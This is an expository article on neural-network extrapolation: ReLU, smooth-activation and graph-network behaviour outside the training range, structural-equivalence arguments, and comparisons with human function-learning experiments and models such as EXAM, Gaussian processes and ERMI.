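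None of these results proves that gradient descent reaches a minimum-norm fit. Hanin considers it plausible when weight decay fades to zero during training, but leaves the question open. In the kernel regime without weight decay, Jin and Montúfar (2020) show in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Mean Squared Error Regression* that a wide network with one hidden layer instead minimizes a weighted total of the squared curvature of its change from the initial function. Squaring penalizes one sharp bend more than many slight ones, so the fit is smooth. For some uniform initializations, it is a natural cubic spline, a standard smooth curve through the data, after a suitable straight line is subtracted from the targets. With normally distributed initial weights, the penalty on curvature far from the origin grows as the fourth power of the distance.

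Jin and Montúfar's one-dimensional theorem covers only the range of the data. But a natural cubic spline has no curvature at its ends, so a straight line is the obvious continuation to compare with the others.

| How to choose the fit to (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 4) | Left slope | Right slope | Output at −5 | Output at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant outside the data | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Smallest weights | 0 to 1 | 2 to 3 | −5 to 0 | 20 to 28 |
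| Smallest weights, with a free linear term | 1 | 3 | −5 | 28 |
| Natural cubic spline, continued straight | 0.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | 32 |
| x² itself | – | – | 25 | 100 |

The three rules based on small weights or low curvature give right-hand slopes between 2 and 3.5, near the slope of 3 between the last two points. This roughly matches the local trend that Ziomek and colleagues saw. The rules do not all give the same slope, and which rule applies depends on details such as how the initial weights are scaled. *Gradient Dynamics of Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks* (2019) finds that the same architecture can behave like a cubic spline or concentrate its bends at the data points, depending on parameterization and initialization. For networks with several inputs, Savarese and colleagues only conjecture what the corresponding penalty is.

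### Smooth activations

Many networks use smooth functions instead of the ReLU. The older ones, tanh and the sigmoid, are S-shaped curves that level off on both sides. Dakhmouche and Gorji (2025) prove in *Why Can't Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?* that a one-input network of either kind approaches a constant on each side of its training interval. At an input x beyond the interval's right-hand end b, the output differs from that constant by at most Ce^(−κ(x − b)), where C and κ are positive numbers that depend on the weights. This happens because, far from the data, every first-layer unit with a non-zero input weight is close to one of its two limits, so the later layers receive nearly constant values.

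The plateau can differ from the value at the last data point. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, trained a sigmoid network with 64 hidden units on x² over [−3, 3]. The target is 9 at both ends, but the network leveled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. Its units reach their limits one by one, and the output keeps rising until they all have.

A network whose predictions level off far from its data can also be wrong. *A Critical Assessment of PINNs and Operator Learning for Geotechnical Engineering* (2025) trained networks on two years of data on soil consolidation, the gradual settling of ground under a load, and tested them up to year ten. All the networks had training errors of about 2 to 3 mm. Outside the training period, the ReLU network's prediction grew linearly, with a typical error of 104 mm. The true curve levels off, as did the predictions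 of the tanh and sigmoid networks, whose activations are bounded. But those predictions flattened out too early and at the wrong value, with an error of 32 mm.

The GELU, common in transformers, multiplies its input z by Φ(z), the standard normal probability used earlier. For large positive z, Φ(z) is almost 1, so the output is almost z. For large negative z, the output approaches zero very quickly. *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations* (2026) shows that its absolute value there is always below the height of the normal bell curve at z. A single GELU unit is therefore nearly straight on one side and nearly flat on the other, so one might expect a GELU network to diverge on one side only.

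Rocha and colleagues found that it usually diverges on both. A unit with a positive input weight grows to the right, and one with a negative input weight grows to the left. Two units with weights 1 and −1 add up to

xΦ(x) − xΦ(−x) = x(2Φ(x) − 1),

which approaches |x| in both directions. Their trained network for x² had 34 hidden units with positive input weights and 30 with negative ones. Its final slopes were 5.50 on the right and −5.93 on the left, close to the parabola's slopes of 6 and −6 at the ends of the training interval. At x = 200 and x = −200 the outputs were about 1,100 and 1,180, where x² is 40,000.

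Of 15 networks with 4 to 128 units, three random seeds per size, 14 diverged on both sides. In the exception, every input weight ended up positive, so the output returned to a constant on the left. The ReLU network f from the start of this section is flat on the left for the same reason. Whether a network diverges on both sides depends on whether it has both positive and negative input weights, so the single-unit intuition is no better for ReLU than for GELU.

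These measurements come from networks with one input, one hidden layer and a symmetric target, so we cannot infer from them how a transformer behaves. Transformers also usually contain layer normalization, which rescales a layer's values to a standard mean and spread. Ziomek and colleagues prove that, for infinitely wide fully connected networks in the kernel regime, a single normalization step keeps the output, averaged over random initializations, bounded over all inputs. They extend the result to almost all popular activation functions. In their experiments with finite ReLU networks, adding one normalization step made the outputs level off soon after the inputs moved beyond the training data.

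## When does a network extrapolate correctly?

A ReLU network eventually becomes linear along any direction away from its training data, so it can stay accurate far from the data only where the target also becomes linear. Even then, training has to produce the right line in every direction. Xu and colleagues describe training sets that lead to this result.

Their Lemma 1 concerns a two-layer ReLU network trained in the kernel regime on a linear target β·x with d inputs. If the training set contains d mutually perpendicular vectors and their negatives, the trained network equals β·x everywhere. So 2d examples can be enough, such as (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) when there are two inputs.

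A network with one input and no added constants in its units shows why the negatives matter. Units with a positive weight are on only for positive inputs, and units with a negative weight only for negative inputs. If the only example is at x = 1, training never adjusts the negative-weight units, and a network that started with zero output still outputs zero for every negative x. It has learned β relu(x). An example at x = −1 trains the remaining units, and the two halves add up to a straight line:

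β relu(x) − β relu(−x) = βx.

With two inputs, each unit switches on or off at a line through the origin, so it is on for exactly one of (1, 0) and (−1, 0). The targets at these points are opposite, so the points affect the kernel prediction at x only through the difference between x's similarities to them. Every unit that is on at x contributes to that difference once. The bends in the two similarities therefore cancel, leaving a multiple of the dot product of x and (1, 0). The whole prediction is linear, so if it is right at (1, 0) and (0, 1), it is right everywhere.

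Real data sets are rarely so tidy, but Theorem 2 requires only that the training support contain a connected region that every ray from the origin meets. As the number of examples grows, the network's predictions then converge to β·x. In two dimensions, the data must surround the origin, as a ring or a centered square does. A square in the upper right quadrant is not enough, however many examples it contains. In a network without added constants, doubling the input doubles the output of every unit and therefore of the network. The output at one point on a ray thus determines the output along the whole ray, so data surrounding the origin determine the output along every ray.

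Coverage of directions also mattered for ordinary networks, which do have added constants. When Xu and colleagues trained networks on linear targets, the extrapolation error was small if the training inputs covered all directions. The error was much larger if one input dimension was fixed or some dimensions were limited to one sign.

These two failures have different causes. If a dimension is constant in the training data, its coefficient can't be distinguished from a constant term, so linear regression with a constant term would fail too. Linear regression would extrapolate correctly from data limited to one sign, but the ReLU network fails because it can also fit those data with a function that bends just outside the region they cover.

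### Building the bend into the architecture

Most target functions of interest are not linear, yet some networks extrapolate well on algorithmic tasks. Xu and colleagues explain this in terms of which part of the task the network has to learn.

The main examples are graph neural networks, which store a list of numbers for each node of a graph. In each round, a small ordinary network computes a message from each of a node's neighbors, and the node combines the messages by adding them or taking the largest or smallest. A last step, the readout, combines the nodes' numbers into an output for the whole graph.

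Consider the shortest distance from a starting node to every other node. The Bellman–Ford algorithm, a standard method, repeatedly updates the distance of each node u:

new distance of u = minimum over neighbors v of (distance of v + length of the link from v to u).

Suppose node u has neighbors at distances 3 and 5 from the source, connected to u by links of length 4 and 1. The candidate distances for u are 3 + 4 = 7 and 5 + 1 = 6, so its new distance is 6. If the graph network already takes the minimum over messages, its small network only has to learn to add two numbers. Addition is linear, so the small network can extrapolate to much longer links, and a larger graph needs only more rounds of the same step.

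If the graph network adds the messages instead, the small network's task is much harder. It receives one neighbor at a time, and its outputs for (3, 4) and (5, 1) must combine to give 6. Exponentials and a logarithm can do this approximately, but a ReLU network cannot continue those curves outside its training range.

*Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths* (2025) works through the algebra for a tiny network with a ReLU on each side of the minimum. For candidates s, it computes

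relu(p × min relu(qs + b) + c).

If p is positive, pq = 1 and pb + c = 0, this equals the smallest s exactly, as long as no ReLU switches off. For example, with q = 2, b = 4, p = ½ and c = −2, the candidates 7 and 6 become 18 and 16. The minimum is 16, and halving it and subtracting 2 gives 6. Infinitely many weight settings meet these conditions, as in the example of the two gauges, but here they all compute the same function, so it doesn't matter which one training finds.

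Xu and colleagues tested the idea on three tasks. The first was to find a graph's maximum degree, the number of links at its best-connected node. Counting links is a linear step, and the readout can take the maximum. The second was to find the shortest path. The third was the n-body problem, in which the network predicts the next velocities of several objects that attract one another by gravity. The test graphs for the first two tasks included unseen structures, link lengths, node features and sizes. The table gives average percentage errors.

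| Task | Version | In distribution | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum degree | sum | 6.5% | 70.6% |
| Maximum degree | maximum | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Shortest path | sum | 6.1% | 43.8% |
| Shortest path | minimum | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| n-body, unseen distances | original inputs | 1.2% | 11.0% |
| n-body, unseen distances | transformed inputs | 0.7% | 1.5% |
| n-body, unseen masses | original inputs | 1.2% | 6.3% |
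| n-body, unseen masses | transformed inputs | 0.7% | 1.1% |

For the n-body problem, the researchers kept the architecture and changed the inputs, which were originally masses, positions and velocities. For each pair of objects, they added the other object's mass times the displacement to it, divided by the cube of the distance. This quantity contains no new information, but it leaves the network only sums and scaling to learn. It is also Newton's law of gravity, up to a constant, so the researchers supplied the law themselves, as with the sine and cosine inputs earlier.

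### The right architecture on the wrong data

A suitable architecture did not guarantee success. Xu and colleagues also trained the maximum and minimum versions on one family of graphs at a time, with these extrapolation errors:

| Training graphs | Maximum degree | Shortest path |
|---|---|---|
| Paths (nodes in a line) | 94.5% | 33.6% |
| Cycles (nodes in a ring) | 6.4% | 13.8% |
| Ladders (two lines joined by rungs) | 11.0% | 11.6% |
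| Trees (no loops) | 0.0% | 19.3% |
| 4-regular (four links at every node) | 12.5% | 0.4% |
| General graphs | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Expanders (few links, but well connected) | 0.1% | 2.4% |
| Complete (every pair linked) | 0.1% | 8.9% |

For maximum degree, errors are large when the network trains on paths, cycles, ladders or 4-regular graphs, because maximum degree is constant within each of these families. Every path with at least three nodes has a maximum degree of 2, for example, so a network that always outputs 2 fits the training data perfectly.

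Theorem 3 of Xu and colleagues gives a condition under which a one-layer network with a maximum readout learns the task in the kernel regime. Each training graph is described by a vector of four numbers: its maximum degree, its minimum degree, and each of these multiplied by the number of nodes that have it. The condition is that the vectors across the training set span all four dimensions. A training set of complete graphs cannot meet it, because all nodes in a complete graph have the same degree, which reduces the four numbers to two. Training on complete graphs still gave an error of only 0.1%, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

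Training on trees worked perfectly for maximum degree but poorly for shortest paths, perhaps because a tree has only one route between any two nodes. Errors on shortest paths were lowest when the training graphs had intermediate density. Xu and colleagues suspect that very sparse and very dense graphs let the network learn a degenerate solution, but they do not prove it.

### Matching the activation to the target

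An engineer can also build the target's nonlinearity into the activation function. Xu and colleagues trained networks with tanh, cosine and quadratic activations on several targets. The networks extrapolated well when the activation resembled the target, but the tanh networks needed a wide training range. Tanh is almost straight near zero (tanh 0.1 is 0.0997), so a narrow range does not show where it levels off. Cosine networks were hard to train on inputs with many dimensions, so the researchers tested them only on inputs with one or two.

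Networks with quadratic units extrapolated a quadratic target when they had two layers but not when they had four. With one input, the two-layer network computes a sum of terms a(wx + b)², plus a constant. The result is a polynomial of degree at most two, however many units the network has, so three exact data points determine it everywhere. Each extra hidden layer doubles the maximum degree, so a four-layer network, with three hidden layers, can produce polynomials of degree eight. Many of these nearly match x² over the training range but not beyond it. An extra term of 0.0001x⁸, for example, adds only 0.0001 at x = 1 but 10,000 at x = 10, where the target is 100.

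This approach seems to require knowing the target's form in advance. In *When do Neural Networks Learn World Models?*, Zhang, Chen and Chen (2025) tried to avoid this by mixing activation functions and letting training select among them. They used a four-layer network in which half the units in each hidden layer were ReLUs, a quarter were quadratic and a quarter were identity units, which output their input unchanged. They expected a bias towards simple solutions to favor the units that suited the target.

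The experiment used 50 polynomials of each degree from one to three, with training on [−1, 1) and testing on [−2, 2). The mixed networks had lower errors than all-ReLU networks at every degree, and much lower errors at degrees two and three. The test was fairly mild, since half of the test range was inside the training range and the rest extended only one unit beyond it. The targets were also polynomials, which squaring is well suited to represent.

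Quadratic units without added constants can produce only even powers of x, but with constants they can also produce odd powers. For instance, (x + 1)² − (x − 1)² = 4x, and a further layer can compute (x² + x)² − (x² − x)² = 4x³. Zhang and colleagues argue that the identity units are essential for producing odd powers, but their quadratic units have added constants and can produce them alone. Identity units do make odd powers easier to represent, which may still greatly affect which function the network learns.

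The same mixture, with GELUs in place of the ReLUs, also helped small transformers predict, from the first three frames, the motion of balls larger and faster than any in training. Both the standard and modified transformers had almost no training error, but the modified ones made smaller errors on the test balls, whether one ball was falling under gravity or two were colliding. Quadratic units suit the falling ball, whose height is a quadratic function of time, better than the collision, where the final velocities depend on ratios of masses, which no polynomial reproduces exactly. Partly suitable units can therefore improve extrapolation even when they can't represent the law exactly.

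A network can also extrapolate poorly when its activation function resembles the target. Rocha and colleagues trained networks on sin(x² + y²) at distances of 1 to 2.2 from the origin and tested them at distances up to 4. Using sine units instead of ReLUs reduced the training loss by a factor of about 6 to 116. At the new distances, the error fell from 2.33 to between 1.10 and 1.31. A model that always output zero would have done better, because the target lies between −1 and 1 and the error could not have exceeded 1. A sine unit takes the sine of a weighted sum of its inputs, so the network still had to approximate the squares.

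### Must the network have the same structure as the process?

Rocha and colleagues argue from cases like these that a model generalizes outside its training distribution only if it computes a representation structurally equivalent to the process that generated the data. The two are equivalent if their parts and operations correspond, and this correspondence preserves the relations among them for every admissible input. For example, a program that squares its input is equivalent to the law y = x², apart from rounding, but a chain of straight segments fitted to the parabola is not, however closely it follows the curve.

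To extrapolate correctly, a network needs an architecture that can represent the underlying process and data that determine which of the representable functions is correct. A ReLU network can represent |x| exactly, and it extrapolates with essentially no error if the training window includes the corner at zero. It can also represent a sawtooth with fifty teeth, but data from three teeth do not determine the other forty-seven.

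The thesis does make predictions if someone already knows the law. Rocha and colleagues propose that, in networks that combine exact and fitted parts, a computed quantity inherits the limits of every fitted part on the path that leads to it. An engineer can apply this rule before running any experiment. Their example uses networks that compute r, the distance from the origin, exactly and then fit a function of r to the target 1/r². By the rule, these networks should handle new angles but not new distances. Their error was 0.049 in distribution, 0.046 at new angles and 4.88 at new distances. Ordinary networks had an error of 2.42 at the new distances, so the built-in symmetry made that failure worse, which the rule does not predict.

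If the law is unknown, we can't compare the representation with it, and accuracy inside the training window can't replace that comparison. A search over formulas can sometimes find the law's structure. Rocha and colleagues recovered sin(x² + y²) from 1,200 noise-free points by searching over combinations of a fixed set of operations. When they removed the sine from the set, the search returned a wrong formula. Its training error was far too large for noise-free data, which exposed the problem, but the search could succeed only if someone had included the right operation.

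Knowing the target law is not enough to determine what a network will learn. For piecewise-linear networks, Rocha and colleagues consider the data sufficient if every corner of the target lies inside the training region. A linear target has no corners, so any training region passes this test. But the networks of Xu and colleagues extrapolated linear targets badly when some input variables had only one sign in the training data. Those data did not rule out the network learning a corner that the target lacks. Rocha and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere that linear targets require diverse data, so the problem is with this particular test, but any replacement would have to account for the network's inductive bias.

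The strength of the thesis also depends on what "generalizes" means. The thesis is close to true by definition if the word means computing the law exactly on every input, but too strong if it means making usefully small errors. For example, if a graph network multiplies each distance-plus-length sum by 1.001 instead of 1, its distances after 20 rounds are at most about 2% too large, however long the links are. Rocha and colleagues themselves mention another exception. If the target levels off, a network with saturating units can stay close to it without having learned anything about the region.

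They state three findings that would refute their position. The first is a network that uses a fitted approximation yet exactly matches a law that is not piecewise linear, even on inputs chosen to make it fail. This would be hard to establish, because a defender of the position could always reply that the network had learned an equivalent structure. The second is an architecture that remains exact from one domain to the next without a person specifying the structure each time. The third is extrapolation that steadily improves with more data or parameters on a law that the architecture cannot represent.

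The third condition is the easiest to test. In support of their view, Rocha and colleagues fitted x² with a network of 12 ReLU units and increased the number of training points from 5 to 150. The error inside the window fell from 0.399 to 0.052, while the number of bends in use rose only from 10 to 12, so the extra data mostly improved the positions of the bends. This is weak evidence about large models trained on many kinds of data. TimesFM forecast the sine wave fairly accurately without any periodic input, which suggests that earlier training can supply some of the structure a designer would otherwise have to build in. Measuring how the error in such forecasts changes with the amount of earlier training would test the third condition directly.

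## Do people and neural networks extrapolate functions alike?

Psychologists have tested people on much the same problem since the 1960s. In these studies of function learning, a person learns how one quantity depends on another from examples in a middle range, then predicts the second quantity for inputs outside that range. People often continue a curve along a nearly straight line, as a ReLU network does, but the causes can differ.

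DeLosh, Busemeyer and McDaniel (1997), in *Extrapolation*, tested 108 students at Purdue University. On each trial, a bar on a screen showed the amount of an unnamed substance on a scale from 0 to 100. The student adjusted another bar, with a scale from 0 to 250, to predict how much arousal the substance would cause, and a third bar then showed the correct answer. Training lasted 200 trials and used only amounts between 30 and 70. Each student learned one of three functions:

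- a line, y = 2.2x + 30;
- a parabola, y = 210 − (x − 50)²/12, which peaks in the middle of the training range;
- an exponential curve that rises steeply and then levels off towards 200.

Some students saw eight amounts many times each, while others saw 20 or 50 amounts fewer times each. Afterwards they all made 45 predictions without feedback, 15 at new amounts inside the training range, 15 below it and 15 above it.

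By the end of training, the average error was 2.4 units on the 250-unit scale, and at new amounts inside the training range it was 3.2. Outside the range, the students gave answers well beyond any they had learned, and in the right direction, but on average they guessed too low for the line and too high for the two curves, on both sides of the range.

Both curves bend downward, so any tangent lies above them, and we would expect someone who continues the local slope to overestimate them. The parabola's tangent at x = 70 falls to 80 at x = 99, where the parabola itself is at 10. Among students who extrapolated in both directions, estimates averaged 81 at the high end of the scale. At the low end, where the tangent and the parabola are again at 80 and 10, their estimates averaged 63.

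Individual students differed widely from these averages. Of the 36 who learned the parabola, 29 extrapolated at both ends and five only at the low end. The remaining two gave answers from the training phase for every value they were tested on. Some students followed the true parabola closely, so others must have stayed above the tangent at the high end for the average to reach 81.

The errors on the linear function are harder to explain, since a simple rule was available and the students were accurate inside the training range. The response scale may account for some of the errors at the high end. It stopped at 250, and the function reaches 248 at x = 99, so the students had far more room to guess too low than too high. At the low end, however, they had more room to guess too high, since the function is 32 at x = 1.

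The number of different amounts had no reliable effect on learning or extrapolation, although one might expect eight pairs to encourage memorizing and fifty to encourage looking for a rule. In a second experiment, DeLosh and colleagues told 24 people only to learn each pair, which concerned a plant hormone and the height of plants, without mentioning that the pairs were related. These people extrapolated from a parabola in nearly the same way as those in the first experiment.

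### ALM and EXAM

DeLosh and colleagues used these results to test models of learning. The associative-learning model, ALM, is a small network with one input unit for each possible amount and one output unit for each possible response. Each amount activates the input units closest to it most strongly, and activation falls off with distance along a bell curve. Training adjusts the connections until the output units' responses match the feedback. The model's average prediction is the mean of the possible responses, weighted by how active their units are.

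A simplified version shows why ALM's predictions level off. Suppose it has learned from the line that 60 goes with 162, 65 with 173 and 70 with 184. The test amount is 90, for which the line gives 228. If similarity falls with distance d as e^(−d²/200), the three learned amounts have similarities of 0.011, 0.044 and 0.135 to 90. Averaging the learned responses, weighted by these similarities, gives 180. At 100, where the line reaches 250, the same calculation gives 182. A weighted average of the learned responses can never exceed the largest one, 184.

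The full ALM has output units for responses that never occurred in training, and each learned response spreads to its neighbors, so the model can predict responses slightly beyond those it was trained on. DeLosh and colleagues tried a wide range of settings, including some that spread the responses so broadly that the model no longer fit the training data well. None made the model extrapolate as much as people did.

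The extrapolation-association model, EXAM, learns in the same way but answers differently. It finds the learned amount closest to the test amount, retrieves the response for it and for its neighbors, and uses them to compute a slope. For a test amount x beyond 70,

prediction = Y(70) + (Y(70) − Y(65)) / (70 − 65) × (x − 70),

where Y is the response that the model has learned. With perfect learning the slope is 11/5 = 2.2, and the prediction at 90 is 184 + 44 = 228, exactly on the line.

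EXAM can also produce the students' low guesses, because it learns amounts at the edge of the range more slowly. These amounts benefit from feedback on neighbors on only one side. Responses start at zero and rise towards the correct value, so slow learning leaves them too low. If Y(70) has only reached 182, which is 2 too low, the slope falls to 1.8 and the prediction at 90 is 218, which is 10 too low. The same shortfall at 30 makes the slope there too steep, so extrapolating downward also gives answers that are too low.

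DeLosh and colleagues fitted each model to the last 50 training trials, then used the same settings to predict the extrapolations. EXAM best matched the direction of the students' errors, though it did less well below the training range for the line. A model that learns a polynomial rule recovered the line and the parabola exactly, so it made none of people's errors. A similar model working with logarithms made errors in the wrong direction in some regions. In *The conceptual basis of function learning and extrapolation*, McDaniel and Busemeyer (2005) later tested EXAM against improved rule models, and EXAM again performed better.

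EXAM reproduced the students' low guesses for the line only with the slower learning that DeLosh and colleagues had estimated separately for that function. When they gave the model the same settings for all three functions, it still overestimated the two curves but continued the line correctly. They also note that a model that stores slopes during training, instead of computing them when it produces an answer, makes essentially the same predictions as EXAM, so even a close match to people's answers doesn't show how people arrive at them.

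### What people expect before they see any data

EXAM computes its slope only from the training pairs. Several experiments indicate that people also rely on expectations that they bring with them.

People may guess low on linear functions because they expect an input of zero to produce an output of zero. Kwantes and Neal returned to these low guesses in 2006, and Jagadish, Thalmann and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning*, describe the result as a bias towards zero offset. On the line y = 2.2x + 30, someone who has learned that 30 goes with 96 and expects the line to pass through the origin would answer 32 at x = 10, instead of 52. This explains low guesses below the training range but not above it, since a line from the origin through the last training point, (70, 184), would be too high at x = 99.

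Knowledge of the subject matter also affects how people extrapolate. Byun's 1995 dissertation, *Interaction between prior knowledge and type of nonlinear relationship on function learning*, found that people tended to rely on their prior beliefs when extrapolating, even after learning the training function very well.

Psychologists have also measured the bias by letting it accumulate from one learner to the next. In an iterated learning experiment, 288 students formed 32 chains of nine. Each student had 50 training trials and then a test, and the test answers became the next student's training data. The first student in each chain learned a rising line, a falling line, a U-shaped curve or random pairs. By the end, 28 chains had settled on a rising line, three had settled on a falling line and one had not settled. Only two of the eight chains that began with a falling line ended with it.

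A small calculation shows why such chains should reveal the bias. Suppose learners consider only a rising and a falling line and give them prior probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Each learner receives one noisy signal that matches the teacher's line 80% of the time, applies Bayes's rule, and adopts a line with the resulting probability. After a "falling" signal, the probability of a rising line is

(0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) ≈ 0.69.

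After a "rising" signal, the probability that a learner adopts the rising line is about 0.97. A learner whose teacher believes in the falling line therefore adopts the rising one with probability 0.8 × 0.69 + 0.2 × 0.97 ≈ 0.75. For the next two learners in the chain, the probability is 0.87 and then 0.90, where it stays. This final value equals the prior probability of the rising line and doesn't depend on what the first teacher believed.

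The result for people fits this account, but the account assumes that everyone has the same prior and chooses answers in proportion to their probability. Because the training amounts covered the whole scale, the chains show which functions people favor when they remember the data poorly, and only indirectly how they extrapolate.

People also expect patterns other than straight lines. According to *A Self-Supervised Framework for Function Learning and Extrapolation* (Segert and Cohen, 2021), Schulz and colleagues proposed in 2017 that people build patterns by adding or multiplying a few simple parts, namely linear trends, regular waves and smooth irregular curves. Adding a trend to a wave gives a wave that climbs, while multiplying them gives a wave whose swings grow. Schulz and colleagues found that people learned curves built from these parts more easily than curves from a very flexible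 family without them. People's own continuations were also closer to those implied by the compositional patterns.

People seem to prefer a line most strongly when they see no simple pattern. *Actively Learning to Learn Causal Relationships* cites evidence that people often fail to extrapolate a complex function and instead return to a line that fits their expectations. People differ in how they extrapolate a V-shaped function. *Evidence for rule versus exemplar learning strategies as stable individual differences* describes a task in which the training inputs run from 80 to 120, and the output falls until 100 and then rises. Some people extend the two arms of the V, while others continue the pattern as a zigzag of falling and rising lines.

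Both continuations fit the training data, but a score based on the V counts the zigzag as a large error. Poor extrapolation scores can therefore conceal a learned rule, and *Extrapolation accuracy underestimates rule learning* (2021) makes this general claim in its title. Differences between people also appear to last. *Function estimation* reports that people who extrapolate along a smooth curve tend to use rules when sorting objects into categories, while those who repeat nearby answers tend to rely on remembered examples.

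### Rules and similarity in one model

ALM relies on similarity, while the polynomial models rely on rules. In *A rational model of function learning*, Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues (2015) show that the two approaches can be the same calculation. They use Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over functions. A Gaussian process assigns every pair of inputs a covariance, which measures how strongly the outputs at those inputs vary together. This covariance is a kernel, and the average prediction has the same form as the kernel regression described earlier, except that it allows for noise.

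If the only observation is a noise-free output of 6 at x = 2, someone who assumes the rule y = wx finds w = 3 and predicts 15 at x = 5. The same prediction can be made from the similarity between inputs. If w has a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1, the outputs at x and x′ have covariance xx′, which serves as the measure of similarity. The observed input has a similarity of 4 to itself and 10 to the new input, so the prediction is 6/4 × 10 = 15, reached without calculating w.

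A different kernel gives a different extrapolation. The radial basis kernel, e^(−(x − x′)²/2), depends only on the distance between inputs. The similarity of 2 and 5 is 0.011, so the prediction is 6 × 0.011 ≈ 0.07. This is close to the prior mean of zero because the kernel gives the new input almost no similarity to the observed one. ALM fails in a similar way, except that its predictions stay near the last response it learned.

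*Modeling human function learning with Gaussian processes*, by Griffiths, Lucas and colleagues, presented the first model to use this idea. The model mixed polynomial kernels with a radial basis kernel, so it could fit almost any smooth curve and still identify a simple one. Lucas and colleagues extended it to divide the data among several Gaussian processes. In this account, how much the prior affects a prediction depends on the evidence. If the single observation above has noise of variance 1, the prediction under the linear kernel drops from 15 to 12, because the prior pulls the slope towards zero. With ten such observations averaging 6, the prediction is 14.6.

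These models still start from kernels that a researcher chose. In *The Human Kernel*, Wilson, Dann and colleagues (2015) instead inferred the kernel from what people drew. They used individual answers because averaging destroys the information needed to infer it. If half the participants draw a wave that starts upward and half draw one that starts downward, the average is a flat line, which no participant drew.

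For each candidate kernel, Wilson and colleagues computed the probability of each person's continuation given the data that person had seen, then chose the kernel with the largest product of these probabilities. This treats the participants as draws from a single shared process, which they admit is not quite right. In a simulation, one continuation was enough to recover the fast variation in a kernel, but several were needed to recover the slow variation. The simulated data came from one kernel and the simulated predictions from another, and the method recovered the kernel behind the predictions, so it can separate a learner's bias from the structure of the data.

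In one experiment, 20 people extrapolated six curves in a row, the last of which repeated the first. On the first showing, their continuations were widely scattered. On the repeat, people appeared more confident, and the inferred kernel was closer to the one that had generated the curves, although it still linked distant points too strongly. Because the visible data were identical both times, the change probably came from the four curves in between altering people's expectations. Practice with the task may also have contributed, and a comparison group that saw unrelated curves in between could have shown whether it did. In another version with ten people and curves that contained trends, participants seemed to expect trends more as they went on.

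Wilson and colleagues also showed 40 people a sawtooth and a step function, both difficult for standard kernels. The answers for the sawtooth fell into three groups, and some people continued the teeth while others did not. In another test, people ranked seven curves that all passed through the same five points. The curve that a standard statistical criterion rated most probable received 37% of the 200 first-place votes, and the function that had generated the points received between 15% and 18%. People were more forgiving of curves that were too smooth than of those that were too wiggly.

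### Networks on the same kinds of task

A network trained on a single function cannot learn such expectations, so the closest comparisons involve networks first trained on many curves.

Segert and Cohen's 2021 network is an encoder, which turns a curve of 100 points into a list of 128 numbers. It learned from pairs of altered copies of the same curve to give both copies similar lists, and to give different curves dissimilar lists. The alterations were flipping the curve vertically, cropping and unevenly stretching it, and rescaling its height. Half of the 500,000 training curves came from 13 patterns that Schulz and colleagues proposed, and the other half came from the flexible family without simple parts.

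To extrapolate, Segert and Cohen added a classifier that identified the kind of curve from the encoder's numbers. A separate linear formula for each kind then predicted the next value from the previous 20. The table gives the average correlation between the predicted and true continuations over the last 20 points when the formulas were fitted to 100 curves of each kind.

| Method | Correlation |
|---|---|
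| One formula for all curves | 0.19 |
| Classifier working directly on the raw curve | 0.29 |
| Best of the four competing encoders | 0.58 |
| Segert and Cohen's encoder | 0.64 |
| Exact inference with the true kernel | 0.84 |

Identifying the kind of curve helped a lot, even when the identification was imperfect. People appear to do something similar, since in other experiments, how they continued a curve depended on which familiar category they thought it belonged to. But Segert and Cohen supplied the categories, with 300 labeled examples of each, and chose training curves that already matched a theory of human expectations. They also scored the network's continuations against the true curves, not people's answers. One alteration, a vertical flip, taught the encoder to treat rising and falling lines as alike, whereas people strongly favor rising lines.

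Segert and Cohen's later paper, *Beyond Transformers for Function Learning* (2023), starts from a transformer that receives 20 points of a curve and predicts the next one. They fed each prediction back in until they had ten new points. The training curves were noisy lines, sine waves and irregular smooth curves in equal proportions.

They made two changes to this transformer. The first was a relational bottleneck, in which the network received only the differences between pairs of values and predicted how the next value would differ from each earlier one. Raising a whole curve by 5 therefore leaves the input unchanged and raises the prediction by 5. The second was a learned window that reduced the influence of distant points on each other. The table shows the mean squared error over the ten new points.

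| Transformer | Lines | Sine waves | Irregular curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.109 | 0.213 | 1.501 |
| Standard with window | 0.368 | 0.056 | 0.810 |
| Relational | 0.073 | 0.163 | 1.109 |
| Relational with window | 0.069 | 0.085 | 1.063 |

People extrapolate lines more accurately than waves. The standard transformer does too, but the version with only the window reverses this order, and its errors on lines are more than six times as large as on waves. The relational versions restore the human order and have lower errors than the standard transformer on all three kinds of curve. This is only a loose similarity to people, because the order of difficulty is just one fact about behavior and many different biases could produce it. The test curves also belonged to the same families as the training curves, so the network had to recognize a familiar kind of curve and continue it.

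Jagadish and colleagues compare a network's predictions with people's. They asked a large language model, Claude 2, to invent about 10,000 everyday prediction problems, such as predicting weight from calories, and to fill in realistic values. About 75% of the relations were linear, 12% exponential, 7% quadratic and 6% periodic. Most of the linear relations had positive slopes, with intercepts near zero. The researchers then trained a transformer on these problems to predict from the examples in its input. After this meta-learning, its weights stayed fixed, so it could learn a new function only from the examples it received. They call the approach Ecologically Rational Meta-learned Inference (ERMI).

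ERMI had larger errors on the functions that people also find harder. Its mean squared error was 0.53 on rising lines and 0.93 on falling ones. It was 0.89 on functions that only rise or only fall, and 1.53 on the rest. Given training examples from the middle of a line, as in Kwantes and Neal's design, its predictions were too low outside the training range, more so below it than above.

The stronger test used hand-drawn answers from an earlier experiment by Little and colleagues. Participants had seen 24 scatter plots of noisy lines, parabolas and cubic curves, and drew the function they thought had generated each one. In one condition the points filled the plot, while in the other they occupied only 40% of it, so people had to extrapolate. The comparison model was trained by the same kind of meta-learning, but on functions drawn from a prior that Lucas and colleagues had designed by hand.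 The numbers are mean squared differences from the participants' answers.

| Model | Points fill the plot | People must extrapolate |
|---|---|---|
| ERMI | 0.0171 | 0.0223 |
| Hand-designed prior | 0.0256 | 0.0424 |

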